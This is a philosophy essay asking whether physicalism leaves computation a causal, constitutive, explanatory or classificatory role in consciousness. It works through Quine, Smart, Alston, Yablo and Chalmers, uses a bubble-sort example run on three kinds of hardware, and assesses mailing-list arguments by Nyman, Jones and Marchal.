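# Does eliminative or reductive physicalism leave computation a special role in consciousness?

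## Physicalism, computation and the question between them

Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly determined by the physical. Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computation is enough for consciousness. Computational functionalists are usually physicalists too. A problem arises when physicalists restate claims about minds and programs as claims about brain processes, voltages and other physical events. If every such restatement succeeds, computation may be only a convenient way of speaking, and it is unclear what it could contribute to an account of consciousness.

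"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) gives as examples the feeling of a scraped knee, the visual experience of colour and the taste of chocolate. Someone under a local anaesthetic may know that their knee is bleeding without feeling the scrape.

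### What physicalists claim

Otto Neurath and Rudolf Carnap of the Vienna Circle brought the word "physicalism" into philosophy in the 1930s. Many readers take Neurath to have meant a thesis about language, that every sentence about someone's psychology means the same as some sentence about physical events in their brain. That is hard to believe because "Rudolph is anxious" does not seem to mean anything about Rudolph's physical makeup, as the entry on physicalism in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out. Later physicalists have mostly made a claim about the world instead, that Rudolph's anxiety is nothing over and above physical goings-on, whatever the word "anxious" means.

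For a long time, philosophers usually explained "nothing over and above" in terms of supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with the philosopher David Lewis's example of a picture made of dots on a grid. Two pictures with the same dots in the same places cannot differ in how symmetrical or cluttered they are. On the physicalist view, the physical features of the world are like the dots, and toothaches and law courts are like patterns in them. More exactly, physicalism is true of our world only if any possible world that duplicates it in every physical respect duplicates it in every respect.

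Supervenience is a minimum requirement for physicalism. The set whose only member is Socrates supervenes on Socrates, because no possible world contains him without it, yet a set is a very different sort of thing from a man. Similarly, a dualist could hold that mind and body are distinct and still accept that mental facts never vary independently of physical ones. Most physicalists have concluded that they need a closer relation than supervenience, but they disagree about what it is.

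Reductive physicalists hold that mental states exist and are identical with physical states or definable through them. Eliminative physicalists hold that some class of supposed mental states does not exist and that only physical states do. Both positions have precedents in the history of science, since scientists identified heat with the motion of molecules and concluded that phlogiston does not exist. Supervenience is compatible with either position, though this is less obvious in the eliminative case. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* illustrates the point with a desk telephone, which has no psychological states, so an exact physical duplicate trivially matches it in all psychological respects. An eliminativist can apply the same reasoning to people.

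Identity claims are also ambiguous between types and tokens. In *Types and Tokens*, Liebesman imagines leaving his daughter a note with the word "remember" once and the word "homework" three times. The note contains two word types and four word tokens. Similarly, pain is a type, and the pain in someone's knee at noon is a token of it. A token physicalist holds that this particular pain is some particular physical event. A type physicalist holds that pain in general is one physical kind, such as the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres. Some dualists can accept token physicalism, because a physical event could also have a non-physical property of hurting. Type physicalism leaves no room for such a property, but it seems to rule out pain in any creature without the right fibres.

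The main argument for physicalism starts from the causal closure of physics. In *Causal Closure of the Physical Domain*, Papineau (2005) formulates this as the principle that every physical effect with a sufficient immediate cause has a sufficient immediate physical cause. Random quantum events leave no room for nonphysical causes, because physical causes still fix their probabilities. When someone's arm muscles contract, the cause is activity in the nerves, which is caused by activity in the motor cortex, and each earlier cause can also be found within physics. Biology is not closed in this way, because biological events can have nonbiological causes, such as the meteorite that helped to kill the dinosaurs.

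Closure alone does not show that everything is physical. Numbers arguably have no physical effects, so they could exist without violating closure. The argument also needs the premise that thoughts and pains have physical effects. By closure, those effects already have sufficient physical causes, so either every such effect has two independent causes, through a coincidence nobody can explain, or the mental cause is the physical cause or at least supervenes on it. Epiphenomenalism avoids this conclusion by denying the premise and holding that conscious states are effects of the brain that have no physical effects themselves. One could also doubt closure, which is an empirical claim. According to Papineau, the evidence for it comes less from physics than from physiology and molecular biology, where researchers since the late nineteenth century have found no sign of special vital or mental forces.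 This is good inductive evidence for closure, though it does not prove it.

### Functional roles and a sorting program

Functionalism defines a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain. On this account, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be rid of the state, anxiety and, unless a stronger desire prevents it, wincing or moaning. C-fibre firing may play this role in humans, but if a silicon state played it in a Martian, the Martian would also be in pain. This is an example of multiple realizability, the possibility that physically different states play the same role in different systems.

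Early functionalists modelled the mind on computers. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam compared mental states with the states of a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised digital computer. A table of instructions completely describes such a machine, and each line has the same form: if the machine is in state *S*ᵢ and receives input *I*ⱼ, it goes into state *S*ₖ and produces output *O*ₗ. The table specifies how each state leads to others, but not what the machine is made of.

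A small program called bubble sort illustrates this. It puts a row of numbers in order by going along the row from left to right and swapping any number that is larger than its right-hand neighbour with that neighbour. It repeats this until a pass makes no swaps. If the row is 4, 1, 3, 2, the first pass turns it into 1, 3, 2, 4 and the second into 1, 2, 3, 4. The third pass makes no swaps, so the program stops.

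Suppose three systems run it. In a laptop, the numbers are patterns of voltage, and a swap is a change in the memory chips. In a machine of cogwheels, each number is the angle of a wheel, and a lever swaps the settings of two neighbours. The third system is a person who knows the rule and moves numbered cards by hand. The three have almost nothing in common physically, yet each goes through the same nine comparisons and the same four swaps in the same order. Each implements the same computation. Implementation is the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out.

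They share a method as well as a result. Another program, merge sort, splits the row in half, orders each half and then merges them. It also turns 4, 1, 3, 2 into 1, 2, 3, 4, but by different steps. Campero and colleagues use these two programs to show that computational functionalism is ambiguous. On one reading, any system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs would be conscious. On the other, how the system gets from input to output also matters, so a bubble sorter and a merge sorter could differ.

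Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software*, complains that philosophers often conflate functionalism with computationalism. He takes functionalism to be the claim that the mind is the functional organisation of the brain, and computationalism to be the claim that this organisation is computational. Together they form computational functionalism, often summed up in the slogan that the mind is the software of the brain. One can hold either claim without the other, so functionalism alone does not imply that the mind computes. A stomach, for example, has a functional organisation because its parts have jobs and affect one another, but few people would say that it works by computing.

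### Why the views go together and why neither entails the other

Suppose pain is whatever state results from injury and causes wincing. Wincing is a muscle movement, so by causal closure it has a sufficient physical cause. The state that fills the role of pain is then very probably physical. Lewis argued along these lines in 1966. Functionalists tend to be physicalists mainly because this argument adds just one premise to their view, causal closure, which is empirical and well supported.

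Physicalists also had reasons to turn to computational ideas. Some had equated each type of mental state with a type of neural state, which seemed to imply that no creature with a brain unlike ours could feel pain, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation. They could avoid that consequence and remain physicalists by defining mental states by their functional roles instead. The computer was a reassuring example because it is a wholly physical object whose inner states lead to sensible outputs by mechanical steps.

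Physicalism does not entail computational functionalism. A physicalist can hold that pain is simply C-fibre firing. On that view, a silicon system could run every computation that the brain of a person in pain runs and still feel no pain, because it would lack the fibres. Biological naturalism also rejects computational functionalism without positing anything non-physical. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) describes it as the proposal that consciousness arises from non-computational aspects of living organisms.

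Computational functionalism does not entail physicalism either. A functional definition specifies a causal role but not what fills it, so an immaterial soul whose states responded to injury and produced wincing would satisfy the functional definition of pain as well as any nerve. Closure makes such souls unlikely, but the definition does not exclude them. Campero and colleagues also report the philosopher David Chalmers's view that, even if dualism is true and experience is something more than computational organisation, a law of nature might still connect the two, so that experience occurs wherever the right organisation does. Computation would then be enough for consciousness even though physicalism was false.

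### Four meanings of "a special role"

The dualist who believes in such a law and the physicalist who believes in functional roles agree that computation is enough for consciousness. They disagree about what computation does. "A special role for computation" can mean at least four things:

- a *causal* role: running the computation brings consciousness about, as striking a match brings about a flame;
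- a *constitutive* role: consciousness consists in running the computation, as a bubble sort consists in certain comparisons and swaps;
- an *explanatory* role: the fact that a brain runs the computation explains why there is consciousness, or why people report it;
- a *classificatory* role: the computation tells us which systems to call conscious.

The causal and constitutive roles are easy to confuse, but on the usual understanding of causes they exclude each other, because a cause is distinct from its effect. In a bubble sort of a deck of cards, the comparisons and swaps cause the cards to end up in order, but they constitute the sort rather than cause it. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, defends a thesis he calls computational sufficiency, that any system organised in the right computational way has a mind. This sufficiency could be causal or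 constitutive, so both dualists and physicalists can accept the thesis.

Chalmers's comparison of cognition with digestion also shows how strong the thesis is. Every physical process, including digestion, implements some computation. But a computer that ran the same computation as a stomach would not digest anything, so the computation is not what makes the process digestion. Chalmers claims that minds are different, and that a system is cognitive "in virtue of implementing some computation". Sorting clearly fits that pattern, since anything that runs a sorting program sorts, whatever it is made of. Much of the dispute over computational functionalism is about whether feeling pain is more like sorting or more like digestion in this respect.

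The claim that computation has an explanatory role is more modest, and Chalmers treats it as a separate thesis. But it may still be trivial. Putnam wrote in 1967 that "everything is a Probabilistic Automaton under some Description" (a probabilistic automaton is a kind of Turing machine). Piccinini objects that if brains compute only in the sense that everything does, we learn nothing specific about the mind by saying that they compute. Computation's explanatory role also depends on what one wants to explain. An explanation of why someone utters the words "that hurts" may or may not explain the pain. Illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist but seems to because of how the brain represents its own states, want to explain only the report.

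Classification is an even weaker role. Computation might reliably indicate consciousness without causing or constituting it, as a thermometer reading indicates a fever. This role now also bears on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems could be conscious. According to Comșa, the leading method is to look in them for mechanisms that neuroscientists have tentatively linked to consciousness in humans, and its findings count as evidence on the assumption that computational functionalism is true.

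A physicalist's restatement of a computation in physical terms does not threaten all four roles equally. The physical description of the laptop's run is a long account of voltages. The other two describe the angles of wheels, and a brain, two hands and some cards. Each description can be complete, in that it leaves out no event, without containing the word "sort". A reductive physicalist will say that in each case the sort was those events, and an eliminativist will say that there were only the events. Either way, it is hard to see what the program could have caused that the voltages had not already caused. But all three systems, starting from 4, 1, 3, 2, stopped after the third pass, and none of the three descriptions gives the reason common to all three systems.

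## Paraphrasing talk of minds and numbers into talk of physical things

Paraphrasing a sentence here means replacing one that seems to refer to a doubtful entity with one that serves the same purpose without referring to it. For example, "The average family has 1.8 children" seems to refer to a family with 1.8 children, but it can be replaced with "The number of children divided by the number of families is 1.8", which mentions no such family. Physicalists hope to paraphrase talk of pains and programs in a similar way. *Word and Object* (1960), by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, gives the best-known account of this strategy and starts from an example in mathematics.

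### Ordered pairs, then numbers, then minds

An ordered pair is two things taken in a particular order, so ⟨Abraham, Isaac⟩ is a different pair from ⟨Isaac, Abraham⟩. Mathematicians use such pairs to treat relations as collections. Fatherhood, for example, becomes the class of all pairs of a father and his child. It is hard to say what sort of thing an ordered pair is, but Quine thinks that nobody needs to know, because mathematicians ask only one thing of them:

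if ⟨x, y⟩ = ⟨z, w⟩, then x = z and y = w.

Anything that meets this condition can serve as the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩. Norbert Wiener used the class {{x}, {y, ∅}}, where ∅ is the empty class, and Kazimierz Kuratowski later used {{x}, {x, y}}. If x and y are whole numbers, the number 2ˣ·3ʸ also works, making ⟨1, 2⟩ the number 18 and ⟨2, 1⟩ the number 12. But 3ˣ·2ʸ works equally well, and it makes ⟨1, 2⟩ the number 12. Quine says all these versions are right. They conflict only over what he calls "don't-cares", features that are irrelevant to the pair's purpose.

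Quine calls this procedure explication. One works out which functions make a troublesome expression worth keeping, then finds a clearer expression that serves them. Quine does not claim that the new expression means the same as the old one, or that it brings out what people had in mind all along. He concludes that "explication is elimination". For example, given Wiener's definition of ordered pairs, one can say that ordered pairs are certain classes, or that there are no ordered pairs and classes serve in their place, and it makes no difference which.

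He treats numbers the same way. Someone who already believes in classes can define numbers as classes, and so need not believe in numbers as well. Gottlob Frege defined seven as the class of all classes with seven members, and John von Neumann defined it as the class whose members are the numbers from 0 to 6. Either definition works, because arithmetic requires only that the numbers form an infinite series in which each member has finitely many predecessors.

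Quine then argues that we learn words for mental states, like "pain", through behaviour that others can observe, such as saying "ouch". If there is a case for mental states behind the behaviour, it is that they help to organise a theory, as molecules do. But states of the body could organise the theory just as well, and everyone already believes in bodies. Nobody can describe these bodily states in detail, but people who believe in separate mental states cannot describe a mechanism for them either. Quine compares introspection to noticing an acid stomach, which people can do without knowing much medicine.

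Quine admits that the mental case is less reductive than the numerical one. Frege's classes let us rewrite whole sentences. "This class has seven members" becomes "this class is a member of N", where N is Frege's class of all seven-member classes, and every part of the new sentence already had a meaning. In "Jones is in pain", we keep the words "Jones is in" and merely come to think of "pain" as naming a bodily state. Quine says that describing that state in physiological terms is a separate and far more ambitious programme.

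Another difference matters more for consciousness, which is that mathematicians agree on the one condition an ordered pair has to meet, but philosophers don't agree on what a substitute for pain has to do. A functionalist might list the causes and effects of pain. Someone who thinks that pain is essentially a feeling will reply that a substitute could meet every condition on that list and still leave out the feeling, which we cannot ignore. Quine's procedure cannot settle this dispute, because it only starts once we have decided what the substitute must do.

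### Eliminating pains and explaining them

Eliminative physicalists deny that there are pains, while explicative physicalists say what pains are. Quine thinks this distinction is "unreal". He compares it with two reactions to the discovery that tables consist of molecules. The physicist Arthur Eddington wrote as if swarms of molecules had replaced the familiar solid table. The philosopher Susan Stebbing defended the common-sense view that the table is still there and that physicists have discovered what it is like inside. Quine saw no reason to prefer one view to the other.

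According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism*, early eliminativists wavered between claiming that there are no mental states, only brain states, and claiming that there are mental states, which are brain states. In 1965, Richard Rorty seemed to make both claims about sensations. William Lycan and George Pappas replied in 1972 that both cannot be true, since a word like "pain" either picks out something real or it does not. The word "demon" does not, because nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome corresponds to a demon.

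This reply refutes anyone who asserts both claims at once, but it is weaker against Quine. He says that all explication is elimination, but he doesn't claim the converse. A replacement counts as an explication only if it does roughly the same jobs as the old expression, and nothing in psychiatry does the job of a demon. So he can agree that demons are gone and still hold that the choice is verbal wherever the match is close. Whether it is verbal for pain then depends on how well brain states match what we believe about pain, and Lewis's definitions of mental states by their causal roles offer a test of that.

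One can also accept that a thing exists but deny that its category is useful to science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of weeds, which exist, although botanists have no use for the category because it depends on what gardeners dislike. One could similarly hold that laptops do sort lists, but that things that sort lists are too mixed a group to interest science. Computation would then lose its role in scientific classification.

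### Smart's topic-neutral analysis

A year before *Word and Object* appeared, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended a physicalism that relies on a different kind of paraphrase in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). He claimed that sensations turn out to be brain processes, in the way that lightning turned out to be an electrical discharge, but he denied that talk of sensations could be translated into talk of brains. A peasant can describe his aches while knowing nothing about neurons, as could Aristotle, who thought the brain was an organ for cooling the body.

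A discovery of this kind requires picking out one thing by two different properties, as astronomers did with Venus before they found that the Morning Star is the Evening Star. Similarly, if an ache is a brain process, people must have been picking it out by some property before they knew any neuroscience. If that property is the way the ache feels, the physicalist seems to have got rid of non-physical processes but still has non-physical properties.

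Smart answered that a person who reports a yellowish-orange after-image is saying roughly that something is happening which resembles what happens when they are awake and looking at an orange in good light. These words are topic-neutral, because they leave open whether what is happening is physical. Similarly, a person who has never heard of doctors may report the doctor's presence by saying "someone is in the room", and it does not follow that two people are in the room.

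So Smart's paraphrase does not itself mention anything physical. It removes an obstacle to identifying sensations with brain processes, and he then argued for the identity on grounds of simplicity. If sensations were outside physics, special laws would have to connect them with arrangements of billions of neurons, and he found such laws incredible. He compared dualism with the naturalist Philip Gosse's theory that God created the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No observation could refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts unexplained.

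### "Anna is in pain"

Following Quine, we can paraphrase "Anna is in pain" as "Anna is in bodily state B". If we define B as "the state people are in when they are in pain", we are still using the word "pain". If we define B as the firing of C-fibres, the paraphrase avoids the word and may describe Anna correctly, but it does not explain what Anna has in common with an injured Martian, or why anyone should mind being in state B.

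Smart's approach gives the paraphrase "something is going on in Anna which is like what goes on when someone who is awake scrapes a knee". But scraping a knee also raises the pulse, so if Anna's pulse has risen because she just ran upstairs, the paraphrase is true of her even if she feels fine. We therefore have to say in what respect what goes on in the two cases is alike. If we say it is alike in how it feels, we bring back the feeling, and the peasant cannot mean that it is alike in which neurons are firing. Smart wrote that his answer depends on whether we can report that two things are alike without being able to say how, and he was not sure that we can. A functionalist would instead say that the two states are alike in their causes and effects, which turns Smart's analysis into a description of a role.

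More recently, Mandik and Weisberg suggest in *Type-Q Materialism* that "there is something it is like for Anna to be in this state" means roughly "Anna is conscious of being in this state". They describe a man who storms around the house snarling that he is not angry. There is something it is like for him to be angry only once he later becomes conscious of his anger. They also suggest that one can plausibly explain being conscious of something in functional terms.

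Many people will feel that this leaves out how pain feels. Mandik and Weisberg reply that such impressions are a poor guide to what a future theory could explain. In the 1920s C. D. Broad was sure that nobody could deduce the properties of silver chloride from lower-level facts, and chemists later learned how to. The example shows that confident intuitions of this sort can be wrong. But chemists had to explain only how silver chloride behaves, and Mandik and Weisberg's opponents deny that pain is only a matter of how something behaves. Mandik and Weisberg reply that our concept of pain may change as the theory improves, which is possible but has not happened yet.

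### "Seven is prime"

Frege's account of numbers does not help a physicalist who wants to posit only physical things, because it treats numbers as classes of classes, which are not physical. Quine still accepted classes because he saw no way to do serious mathematics without them.

Some number words are easy to paraphrase away. "There are two coins on the table" can become "there is a coin on the table, and another coin, and no further coin". A longer sentence works for seven coins. But "seven is prime" is not about any particular coins. John Stuart Mill thought arithmetic was a very general natural science. The survey *Realism and Anti-Realism in Mathematics* explains that, on his view, "2 + 1 = 3" means that adding one object to a pile of two gives three objects. "Seven is prime" would then mean that nobody can divide a pile of seven objects into two or more equal piles with more than one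 object in each.

This paraphrase works for seven but fails for very large numbers. Suppose the universe contains fewer than 10²⁰⁰ objects. Then there are no piles of 10²⁰⁰ objects, so it is trivially true that nobody can divide one into equal piles, and the paraphrase makes 10²⁰⁰ prime, although it is an even number. We could talk about piles that might have existed, but then we would no longer be describing only the physical objects that exist.

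We cannot paraphrase arithmetic as talk about the brains of the people who do it. Suppose "seven is prime" meant that mathematicians' brains are in a certain state, such as believing that seven is prime. Then "91 is prime" would be true if they all believed it, even though 91 is 7 × 13. The paraphrase also fails for truths that nobody has thought of. An odd number with a trillion digits that nobody has ever considered is either prime or not, but no brain is in any state about it. Appealing to what a brain would conclude if it checked correctly does not help, because "correctly" can only mean "in accordance with arithmetic".

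Fictionalists give up the search for a paraphrase. Hartry Field introduced fictionalism about mathematics in 1980, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fictionalism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* classes it as a version of nominalism, the view that there are no mathematical objects. For a fictionalist, "seven is prime" is not literally true, because there is no such thing as seven. It is correct only according to the standard story of arithmetic, much as "Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is correct according to the Holmes stories. Fictionalism accounts better for the number nobody has thought of, because a story can have consequences that nobody has noticed. But the fictionalist then has to explain what makes something follow from a story, and it is not obvious that this is a physical fact.

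Stephen Yablo holds that we speak of numbers figuratively. A physicist who wanted to relate masses, distances and velocities without mentioning numbers would need an endless sentence of the form "either the mass is this and the distance is that and the velocity is so, or ...". Talking as if there were numbers is much easier, and what the physicist conveys is still about bodies. The Oxford Review of Books describes the aim as getting the benefits of abstract objects without having to say that they exist. In *You Can't Mean That*, Hoffman (2006) reports that John Burgess and Gideon Rosen find it implausible that mathematicians are speaking in metaphors. She replies that Yablo could instead recommend treating mathematics as a fiction, whatever mathematicians now mean by it. David Liggins doubts Yablo's explanation of how numbers help us to say more, and offers a simpler one.

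Yablo also appeals to figurative speech in arguing against Quine, who thought that we should believe in whatever exists according to our best theories, once we have paraphrased away what we can. *Yablo, Quine and Carnap on ontology* (1Z, 2009), a summary posted to an internet discussion group, presents Yablo's argument that this approach is circular. We should believe in numbers only if the literal part of our theories mentions them, but to know whether that part is literal, we would already have to know whether there are numbers. If Yablo is right, someone can tell us something true about a laptop by saying that it is running a program, without having settled whether programs exist.

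### "The laptop is sorting a list"

This sentence is easier to paraphrase than the other two. The list becomes a row of memory cells, and the numbers become patterns of voltage in the cells. "Larger than" becomes whatever physical relation between two patterns makes the circuit swap them. "Is sorting" becomes "is going along the row swapping neighbouring patterns that stand in this relation, and will stop after a pass with no swaps". The result mentions neither numbers nor sorting. If it includes the wiring as well as the events of this run, it also implies what the laptop would have done with a different list.

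The paraphrase in terms of voltages does not apply to the cogwheels or to the person with the cards, so it loses what the three systems have in common. To cover all three, we have to leave out the voltages and speak topic-neutrally, as Smart did. Each system has a row of items and an ordering of them, swaps neighbours that are out of order, and stops after a pass in which it has found none. This description explains why all three stopped after the third pass when they started from 4, 1, 3, 2. But it is the functional description of a bubble sort without the word "sort", so it has not removed the computation.

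Even the topic-neutral version does not distinguish a laptop sorting prices from one sorting temperatures. It also leaves out the idea of a mistake. If a faulty chip stops the sorting at 1, 3, 2, 4, a physicist can describe everything the chip did without implying that anything went wrong.

These losses are still smaller than those for pain. We can say that the three sorting systems are alike in their comparisons and exchanges, whereas Smart could not say in what respect Anna's state resembles that of someone with a scraped knee. If we could specify the resemblance between pain states too, a topic-neutral paraphrase could also capture pain.

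### What a successful paraphrase proves

William Alston argued in *Ontological Commitments* (1958) that a successful paraphrase does not eliminate what it avoids mentioning. If he is right, then even if all three paraphrases had worked perfectly, it would not follow that there are no pains, numbers or computations. One of his examples is the sentence "There is a possibility that James will come", which a philosopher who is suspicious of possibilities might replace with "The statement that James will come is not certainly false". If the two sentences make the same assertion, anyone who utters the second is also asserting that there is a possibility. If they do not, the philosopher has not shown that we can say what we wanted to say without possibilities.

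A paraphrase therefore carries commitments in both directions. If "the laptop is sorting" and a long sentence about voltages make the same assertion, accepting either one commits us to both sorting and voltages. Alston imagines a man afraid of policemen, who would not be reassured to learn that he can always say "Policemanship is exemplified around the corner" instead of "There is a policeman around the corner".

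One might object that the paraphrase drops a claim the original sentence makes, that possibilities are ultimately real. Alston replies that there is no evidence that ordinary speakers make this claim. A metaphysician might make it, but then the paraphrase does not say what the metaphysician meant.

Quine's better answer is that he claims only that the new sentence does the jobs worth doing, not that it means the same as the old one. Alston leaves room for this answer. He says that a scientist would give up the claim that electrons exist if someone produced a different theory that did the same jobs and contained no sentence synonymous with that claim. But then the argument for elimination depends on the merits of the new theory. To judge those merits we have to agree on which jobs are worth doing, and that is what the two sides dispute about pain.

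Physicalists therefore need a reason to prefer the physical side. Quine's reason is that the bodily states exist anyway, and Smart's is simplicity. Mandik and Weisberg add that everyone in the debate, including Chalmers, believes in physical objects because they explain the regularities in our experience. They think the same standard counts against non-physical qualities, which explain very little. To apply this standard to computation, we have to ask whether saying that the laptop is sorting explains anything that the voltages do not. It does seem to explain something they do not, namely why three such different systems all stopped after the third pass.

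Alston thought paraphrases were useful for a different reason. "There is a possibility that James will come" looks like "There is a fruit that James will eat", which tempts people to ask what possibilities are made of or where they are. The temptation goes away once we see that we can say the same thing in a sentence with a different structure. "There is a program in the laptop" also looks like "There is a fan in the laptop". Once we paraphrase it, we can see that we need not look for an extra component that pushes the voltages around, but we can't conclude that the laptop isn't running a program.

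### Programs as abstract objects and computing as a process

"Computation" can refer to an abstract object or to a physical process. Bubble sort, considered as an abstract object, has no location and would survive the destruction of every computer. The sorting that a particular laptop does uses electricity and warms the case. Fictionalists deny that abstract objects exist, but their arguments do not apply to the process in the laptop. Similarly, someone who denies that the waltz exists as an abstract object can still watch people waltzing.

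Peter Jones, posting as 1Z, relied on this distinction in an exchange with Bruno Marchal. Marchal argues that if the mind is a computation, the physical world must somehow arise from arithmetic. Jones answered, "I can keep CTM [the computational theory of mind] and materialism by rejecting Platonism". By Platonism he meant the view that numbers and programs really exist outside the physical world. He argued that if they exist only in a manner of speaking, no abstract program could be producing him, because he really exists. Marchal replied that he assumed only that statements of arithmetic are true or false independently of us, and that a separate argument, about a film of a running computer, rules out Jones's position.

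Whether or not that argument works, Jones is right that the computational theory of mind does not need abstract programs. Without them, the theory does need a new definition of implementation, because implementation can no longer be a relation between a physical system and an abstract computation. We can instead say that a system implements bubble sort if the topic-neutral description of a bubble sort is true of it. That description is abstract only in the sense that it leaves out detail, as a map does, and it can still be accurate or inaccurate. The numbers in a computation raise no special problem, because physicists use numbers too. If "the voltage is 3 volts" can correctly describe a wire even though there is no such thing as the number three, then "the laptop is sorting 4, 1, 3, 2" can correctly describe a laptop.

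A physicalist who wants to eliminate computing as a physical process needs an argument beyond paraphrase. Nyman (2009), in *Can mind be a computation if physics is fundamental?*, calls "computation" a convenient shorthand that we can drop without changing anything that happens in the machine. But we could drop the word "voltage" without changing the machine either, so his case has to depend on what causes what.

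## The argument that physics leaves computation no causal work

Nyman posted his argument in July 2009 to the Everything List, the internet discussion group where Jones and Marchal also wrote. It concerns conscious experience, and he addressed it to people who think both that experience is real and that physics describes what fundamentally exists. Eliminativists could stop reading, he said, since on their view there is nothing further to explain. In outline, the argument is:

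1. Physical causes are enough. Anyone who takes physics as a description of reality must hold that physical things and their relations do all the causing, and that any higher-level causes supervene on them.
2. Talk of weather, oceans or computations is shorthand for physical events.
3. We can drop the concept of computation without changing any of those events.
4. Whatever produces experience must be something real, and not only a way of describing something else.
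5. So computation does not produce experience.

Nyman needs the fourth premise but doesn't state it. He supports the third by following a program from somebody's ideas to ink on paper, key presses, voltages and lit pixels. Each physical state leads to the next by physical means, though somebody may look at the screen at the end and think of what happened as a computation. Nyman says that "spooky" computational relationships could not reach across the circuits and change the outcome, and would not need to. He concludes that running programs "literally don't exist in the world".

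The third premise adds little, because the same is true of the concept of voltage. We cannot take away the sorting itself and leave the voltages and the wiring as they are. So the argument depends on the first two premises.

Nyman concludes that physicalists can keep the computational account of the mind only if they eliminate the mind. On his view, a computation exists only for someone who thinks of a machine as computing, so if minds were computations, they too would be only ways of thinking about brains. Nyman does not want to eliminate the mind, and he is not committed to the computational account. He suspects that physics is incomplete as an account of the mind, or else wrong.

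### Marchal's reversal

Nyman saw one way to keep both the mind and the computational account. Computational relations can be causes only if they are as fundamental as physicists take physical relations to be. Everything else, including physics, must then supervene on them. Marchal accepts this consequence. He takes only the natural numbers, with addition and multiplication, as basic and tries to derive the appearance of a physical world from them.

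Marchal sketched the argument in the September 2009 thread that 1Z had opened. If you would survive a surgeon replacing your brain with a digital computer, then your present state is a state of some program. Marchal describes a program, the universal dovetailer, that generates every possible program and runs them all, doing a little of each in turn so that no endless program keeps the others from running. It passes through your present state in infinitely many different computations. You cannot tell which of them you are in, so what you should expect to experience next depends on all of them together. The laws of physics would be the regularities in those expectations. For most of the argument, Marchal assumes that a physical computer runs the dovetailer. He then uses his argument about a film of a running computer to remove that assumption, which leaves only arithmetic.

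Jones objected that being independent of any particular hardware is different from being independent of all hardware. A song can survive the loss of any one recording, but that doesn't mean anyone could hear it if there were no recordings and no singers. Another member, Brent Meeker, complained in the same thread that Marchal's theory had predicted nothing except too many disorderly experiences, which list members called the white rabbit problem. Marchal replied that the theory was testable, but he agreed that it had not yet led to new physics and said he didn't expect it to for centuries.

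Nyman also asked Marchal what consciousness does if physical causes already account for behaviour. Marchal answered that the physical world is not causally closed, because it is not fundamental. He said that consciousness helps programs speed themselves up relative to the computations they most probably belong to. He mentioned theorems by Kurt Gödel and Manuel Blum about shorter proofs and faster programs, but did not explain there how they apply to experience.

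The reversal probably does not give computation the causal work that Nyman denied it. If only numbers, addition and multiplication are basic, talk of programs is shorthand for very complicated facts about numbers. By Nyman's reasoning, we could drop the concept of a program without changing any of those facts. Marchal can reply that computations are real even though arithmetic fixes them. But a physicalist can say the same about computations that physics fixes, which would make the reversal unnecessary. Arithmetical facts also do not occur in time, so Marchal would have to explain in what sense they could cause anything.

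### Jones's nine steps

Jones rejected Marchal's reversal, but he too doubted that programs could cause consciousness. Nyman (2009), in *Re: Dreaming On*, quotes an argument by Jones that runs as follows:

1. Computational functionalism associates consciousness with a particular program, C.
2. Suppose that C causes consciousness by way of the causal powers of its hardware.
3. Then running C always has the same effect.
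4. Running a program is a physical process with physical effects.
5. Causes of the same kind have effects of the same kind, so causation belongs to types and not to tokens.
6. The physical effects of running a program depend on the hardware. Computers with valves give off heat, and computers with cogwheels make a noise.
7. So running C on different hardware will not have the uniform effect that the theory requires.
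8. Programs are not physical types or natural kinds, and in that sense they are abstract.
9. So even running programs are too abstract to cause consciousness.

Jones responds to the point that a running program, unlike a program considered as an abstract object, is a physical process. He grants this in step 4 but argues that it is not enough. Steps 5 to 8 are the weak part of the argument.

Step 5 is plausible if it means that events of one kind share some kind of effect, but false if it means that they share all their effects. Two struck matches may both light, for example, while only one burns someone's thumb. An event also belongs to many kinds at once. The laptop's run is both a flow of current, which heats the case, and a bubble sort, which leaves the row in order.

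Step 6 is true of heat and noise, but not of everything a computer does. In the same notes, Jones says that software basically determines a computer's external behavior, and that differences in heat and noise are usually uninteresting. So by his own account, different machines running the same program have effects in common.

Step 7 therefore does not follow, as Jones's own example shows. A brass key and an iron key both open the door, but only the iron key sticks to a magnet, so different materials can share one effect and differ in another. To reach step 7, Jones needs a further premise, that causing consciousness is more like sticking to a magnet than like opening a door. He thinks this may be true, but the nine steps give no reason to believe it.

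One could defend step 7 by arguing that even the ordered row is physically different in each case, since it consists of voltages in the laptop and of cards on the table. We could give all three systems a common physical effect by having each ring a bell when it stops. But the laptop would ring its bell through a wire, the cogwheels through a lever, and the person by hand. If consciousness were a separate effect of computation, as the sound of the bell is, we would expect something to connect each kind of hardware to it, and nobody has found such connections. A dualist can appeal to a special law of nature, as Chalmers does, but a physicalist can't, so the argument is a difficulty for physicalists who think that computation causes consciousness as a separate effect.

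Step 8 is right that physicists have no use for the kind "bubble sort", but they have no use for the kind "key" either, and that doesn't make keys too abstract to open doors. A key opens a door because of its shape, which a brass key and an iron key can share. The question for computational functionalists is whether the organisation of a computation is a real feature of a machine in the way that shape is a real feature of a key.

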